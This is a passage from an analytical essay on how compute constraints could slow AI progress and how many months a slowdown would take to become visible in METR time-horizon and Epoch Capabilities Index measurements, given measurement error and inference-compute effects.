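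Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but it needs hundreds of billions in annual revenue to recoup its commitments, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. If investors withdraw while demand is strong, a laboratory has a reason to move chips from research to serving paying customers. If they withdraw because customers are leaving, the laboratory can use the freed chips for research, as long as it can still pay for them.

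A bankruptcy wouldn't destroy the chips either. Lenders have committed $34.5 billion for Google chips that Anthropic will lease, and they release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. If Anthropic defaulted, the chip company Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale. Another lab might then use the same chips at a lower rent, so research compute would fall less across the industry than at the company that failed.

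A supply limit affects laboratories differently, because they still have money but can't buy enough chips. Earlier orders protect them less, since a shortage can delay those too. Their main protection is outbidding other users, which favours the richest laboratories. Prices show that this competition has started. Epoch AI reported in May that the cost of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30% in 2026. New factories take four to five years to build, so they can't relieve a shortage quickly, but the long construction time also gives laboratories some warning.

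A legal cap could take effect much faster. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. If a government responded by limiting the compute a laboratory may use, new chips would not help a laboratory already at the limit. After the law was announced, the laboratory could keep adding research compute only until the law took effect, and from then on only by moving chips from serving users to research.

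The effects of a law would depend heavily on what it restricted. Under a cap on research compute alone, a laboratory couldn't even move chips from serving users to research. If the law limited only the size of individual training runs, experiment compute could keep growing, and algorithmic progress would slow less. But the laboratory couldn't use a backlog to train larger models, as it still could after a funding collapse. A ban on buying new chips would let laboratories keep using the chips they had and rent existing ones from other companies, so its effects would be closer to those of a supply limit.

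## How soon a slowdown would show in capability measurements

AI progress may slow for months before anyone outside the laboratories can tell. Companies release models at irregular intervals, every score has a margin of error, and one disappointing model may not reflect a wider slowdown. Observers therefore have to wait until the best models fall further below the old trend than chance would explain. Any forecast of when a slowdown will be obvious should add this wait to the delays in hardware and research.

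### The trends in late 2026

In January 2026, METR published new estimates of how fast time horizons were growing (METR 2026), and in November it added much longer tasks to its tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The table compares METR's figures with Epoch AI's for the Epoch Capabilities Index.

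| Measure | Period | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon, January estimate | 2019–2025 | Doubles every 196 days |
| 50% time horizon, January estimate | Since 2023 | Doubles every 131 days (107–161) |
| 50% time horizon, January estimate | Since 2024 | Doubles every 89 days |
| 50% time horizon, November estimate | Recent models | Doubles about every 3.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Before April 2024 | About 8 points a year |
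| Epoch Capabilities Index | Since April 2024 | About 15 points a year |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Since September 2024 | 14 points a year |

Neither measure shows a slowdown. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index in September. That is within a point of the trend since September 2024.

The earlier pace is also uncertain, which makes a departure from it harder to recognise. If METR finds next year that time horizons are doubling every 131 days, progress will have slowed by a third compared with the trend since 2024, but not at all compared with the trend since 2023. Specialists also misjudge the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she considered the forecast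 much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### When a halved pace becomes visible

Suppose the doubling time goes from four months to eight. Eight months later, time horizons have doubled once instead of twice, so they are half as long as they would have been on the old trend. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, which is roughly a factor of two in each direction. A single measurement with that precision would start to look inconsistent with the old trend after about eight months.

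Comparing models with each other can reveal a slowdown sooner than METR's intervals suggest, because those intervals describe how much a result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, while the models mostly attempt the same tasks. If those tasks happen to suit AI systems, every model's time horizon comes out too long, but the ratio between two models' horizons hardly changes. If three-quarters of the variance in each measurement came from this shared source, comparing one model from before the slowdown with one from after it would reveal the change in about six months. If the errors were independent, it would take about twelve months, because both measurements would add their own error.

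METR ran five models on the same tasks with two different sets of testing software, and the time horizons differed by about a third at most, much less than a factor of two. This is some evidence of how large the errors are when the tasks stay the same. It misses any error that comes from a model being unusually good at these particular tasks by chance, because that model would do well both times.

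The comparison becomes less reliable when a model solves almost every task, because its time horizon then depends on the few it fails, and a couple of lucky successes can lengthen it a lot. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the human time for 26 of those without measuring it. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives a time horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is two and a half doublings above the estimate. With an interval that wide, a halving of the pace could take 20 months to detect. Testing both models on the same tasks helps little, because hardly any of the tasks are difficult enough to separate two strong models.

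This is why METR had regarded time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable. Its longer tasks should raise that ceiling, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Changing the tasks also changes the results for existing models. The January revision lowered the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because of the new tasks. A similar revision during a slowdown could hide or exaggerate it. METR can guard against this by running older models on the new tasks, but only while companies still offer those models.

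The index should show a slowdown somewhat sooner. If the best models' scores rise by seven points a year instead of 14, they fall behind the old trend by about 0.6 points a month. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about 3.2 points on either side of its score of 162.5, and the shortfall would reach 3.2 points after about five and a half months.

As with time horizons, the interval probably overstates the error in comparing models. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 reasoning models set new records on the index. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points around a straight-line fit, much less than the published intervals would suggest. After four months at half the old pace, new records would be about two standard deviations below that line.

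One low score would still be weak evidence of a slowdown. GPT-5 Pro set a record in October 2025 that was about two points below the trend line, and six months later GPT-5.5 Pro was one and a half points above it. An observer would want two or three low scores in a row, which would take around half a year, since records have come about every seven weeks and would come less often in a slowdown.

Published scores can also change by a few points, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new models and benchmarks, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. A single index can hide a slowdown in one field. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a six-point difference that equals about five months of progress.

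The calculation so far assumes that the pace drops suddenly. The next table extends it to the patterns discussed earlier and gives the time until the shortfall equals the uncertainty in one score, taken as 3.2 points on the index or one doubling of the time horizon. It assumes that both measures rise steadily with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The second and fourth rows use the earlier working rates and a λ of 0.4.

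| What happens to the pace of progress | Months until the index shows it | Months until time horizons show it |
|---|---|---|
| It halves at once | 5.5 | 8 |
| Budgets go flat and there is no backlog | 6.5 | 9 |
| It fades, halving every two years | 15 | 18 |
| Compute growth halts, with a two-year backlog | 22 | 25 |

The slowdown in capability gains stays within the measurements' margin of error for more than a year. Greenblatt's estimate of two to three years is for when the slowdown becomes obvious, so at least half a year of it could be the time it takes to notice.

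### What can hide a slowdown

A model's test score depends partly on how much compute it uses to answer, known as inference compute. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they reply, and a longer chain usually improves the answer. A laboratory whose models had stopped improving could therefore keep raising their scores for a while by letting them think longer.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that much recent progress came about this way. The reinforcement learning behind the first reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training. It made the models somewhat better at a given answer length, but most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. From OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimated that raising a score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute, or 10,000 times as much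 reinforcement learning. He also cited estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute has about the same effect as a 100-fold increase in training compute.

At that exchange rate, a laboratory could make up for a year without growth in training compute by using about 6.5 times as much compute for each answer. After two years it would need 43 times as much. A test that doesn't measure cost would show no change, even as the cost of each task rose rapidly. Ord said he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising partly for this reason. He expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026, because laboratories still had room for perhaps two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning.

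One critic agreed that reinforcement learning had helped mainly by making longer reasoning useful, but rejected Ord's claim that pretraining had stalled. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the last, so GPT-4.5's tenfold increase should have brought only a modest improvement. On this view, reinforcement learning is a one-time boost, and pretraining will drive most progress again as larger data centres open. Ord replied that the scaling laws might well hold, but that companies were increasing pretraining compute more slowly each year and getting less practical benefit from each tenfold increase.

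If the critic is right, one source of progress may replace another without visibly changing the overall trend. Another reader asked whether the value of AI systems might be growing as fast as their costs. If so, companies could afford to hide a slowdown for longer by spending on inference.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay written after METR's January update, also predicts that the boost from reinforcement learning will fade in 2026 or 2027. It estimates that time horizons are growing about 10x a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. METR's November figure is the same, so no fade had appeared by then.

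Recent prices also count against the idea that laboratories are just spending more on each answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. This may be better evidence of how quickly companies can make an existing level of capability cheaper than of progress at the frontier. Inference spending still matters at the top of the ranking. thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting and ties with its rivals one setting lower. Comparing models at a fixed cost per task would make it harder for higher inference spending to mask a slowdown.

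Training on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks use can also hide a slowdown. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and most benchmarks consist of such tasks. In November METR also tested AI systems on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the systems designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them have the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

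Those results concern the level of ability, which could be low and still rising quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, the company's agents raised their success rate on real research tasks from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

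Observers of the same laboratory over the same months could see rapid progress or almost none, depending on the success rate they use. A simple logistic curve through OpenAI's four figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, or one doubling every five months. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, though these two values are rough extrapolations to tasks much shorter than those in the data.

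A measure taken during training might reveal some slowdowns earlier. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity, a figure calculated from loss, improved over time, and proposed it as a way to track the pace of AI. Longer chains of thought can't improve perplexity, and it has no ceiling like the one on METR's tasks. But like loss, it wouldn't show most of a slowdown in reinforcement learning.

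### The reports of a wall in late 2024

In November 2024, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading laboratories were getting diminishing returns from larger models. The Information reported that Orion, the OpenAI model later released as GPT-4.5, had disappointed the company in internal tests. *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* (Booth, 2024) collected the reactions. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, said that "it seems like we are stuck". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that gains from bigger models had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "there is no wall".

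Most of these people had something to gain from being believed. Altman and Amodei ran companies that depended on investors' confidence, and Sutskever had founded a rival with fewer chips. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, thought expectations inside the labs had been too high. He pointed out that GPT-4 had come 33 months after GPT-3, so a lull of some months was normal.

Epoch AI later found that progress on its index had been nearly twice as fast since April 2024, seven months before the reports. Any flat period came in the year before that. The highest score rose by only 1.4 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a new version of GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, although the early scores are uncertain by about five points.

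The reports were partly right about pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, less than half the pace of reasoning models. But the reports treated pretraining as the only source of progress, when OpenAI had already released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September. After compute growth slows, it would also be easy to mistake a disappointing large model for a general slowdown, or to miss a real slowdown because a new method is producing gains.

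### Looking for a lag in past data

If capability follows compute after a delay, a change in the growth of compute should show up later as a change in the pace of progress. The delay can be measured only if both growth rates change. Whitfill and colleagues assume constant growth in both compute and time horizons, and under that assumption a one-year delay fits as well as no delay.

Epoch AI found that AI chip sales surged in 2023. Capability gains sped up in 2024, starting in April on the index and in October in METR's series. Perhaps laboratories needed about a year to turn the new chips into better models.

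The scores of models without reasoning give this idea some support. The best score among them rose by ten points between April 2024 and February 2025, much faster than in the year before. If reasoning were the only cause of the acceleration, their scores should have kept rising at the old pace. But the early scores are imprecise, and companies may have used reasoning models to improve the training data of ordinary ones.

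The rival explanation is that the discovery of reasoning models would have sped up progress at any rate of chip sales. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was one line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which used unusual machine learning problems and allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This suggests that the speedup came from methods that work best on certain tasks, since more compute might be expected to help more broadly. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure.

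The two explanations also overlap. Laboratories may have needed the new chips to find out how to train reasoning models, and they certainly needed chips to run them. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so it can't separate their effects with its data.

The slower growth in chip sales after 2023 also counts against a one-year delay. With such a delay, progress should have slowed in 2025, but the index kept rising along the same line into mid-2026. This could be because leading laboratories such as OpenAI expanded their own compute more steadily than sales grew. If so, the surge in sales may not have sped up their compute growth either, in which case capability gains could not have been a delayed response to it.

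Even if the surge did cause the acceleration, this one episode only narrows the lag to between about four months (from the end of 2023 to April 2024) and 21 months (from the start of 2023 to October 2024).

A more recent change of pace is also a poor test. METR investigated Anthropic with access to internal data, and thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its findings. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and attributes most of the current speedup to AI systems that help with research. The change is much less clear in public models alone. Outsiders could therefore miss even a doubling of the pace at one laboratory for about a year, and might take as long to notice a slowdown.

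The training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 can't supply the missing evidence, because they lasted only weeks and chips kept arriving in the meantime. The index rises 14 points a year, so even a complete stop of four weeks would reduce its gain by about one point, which is less than the usual scatter around the trend.
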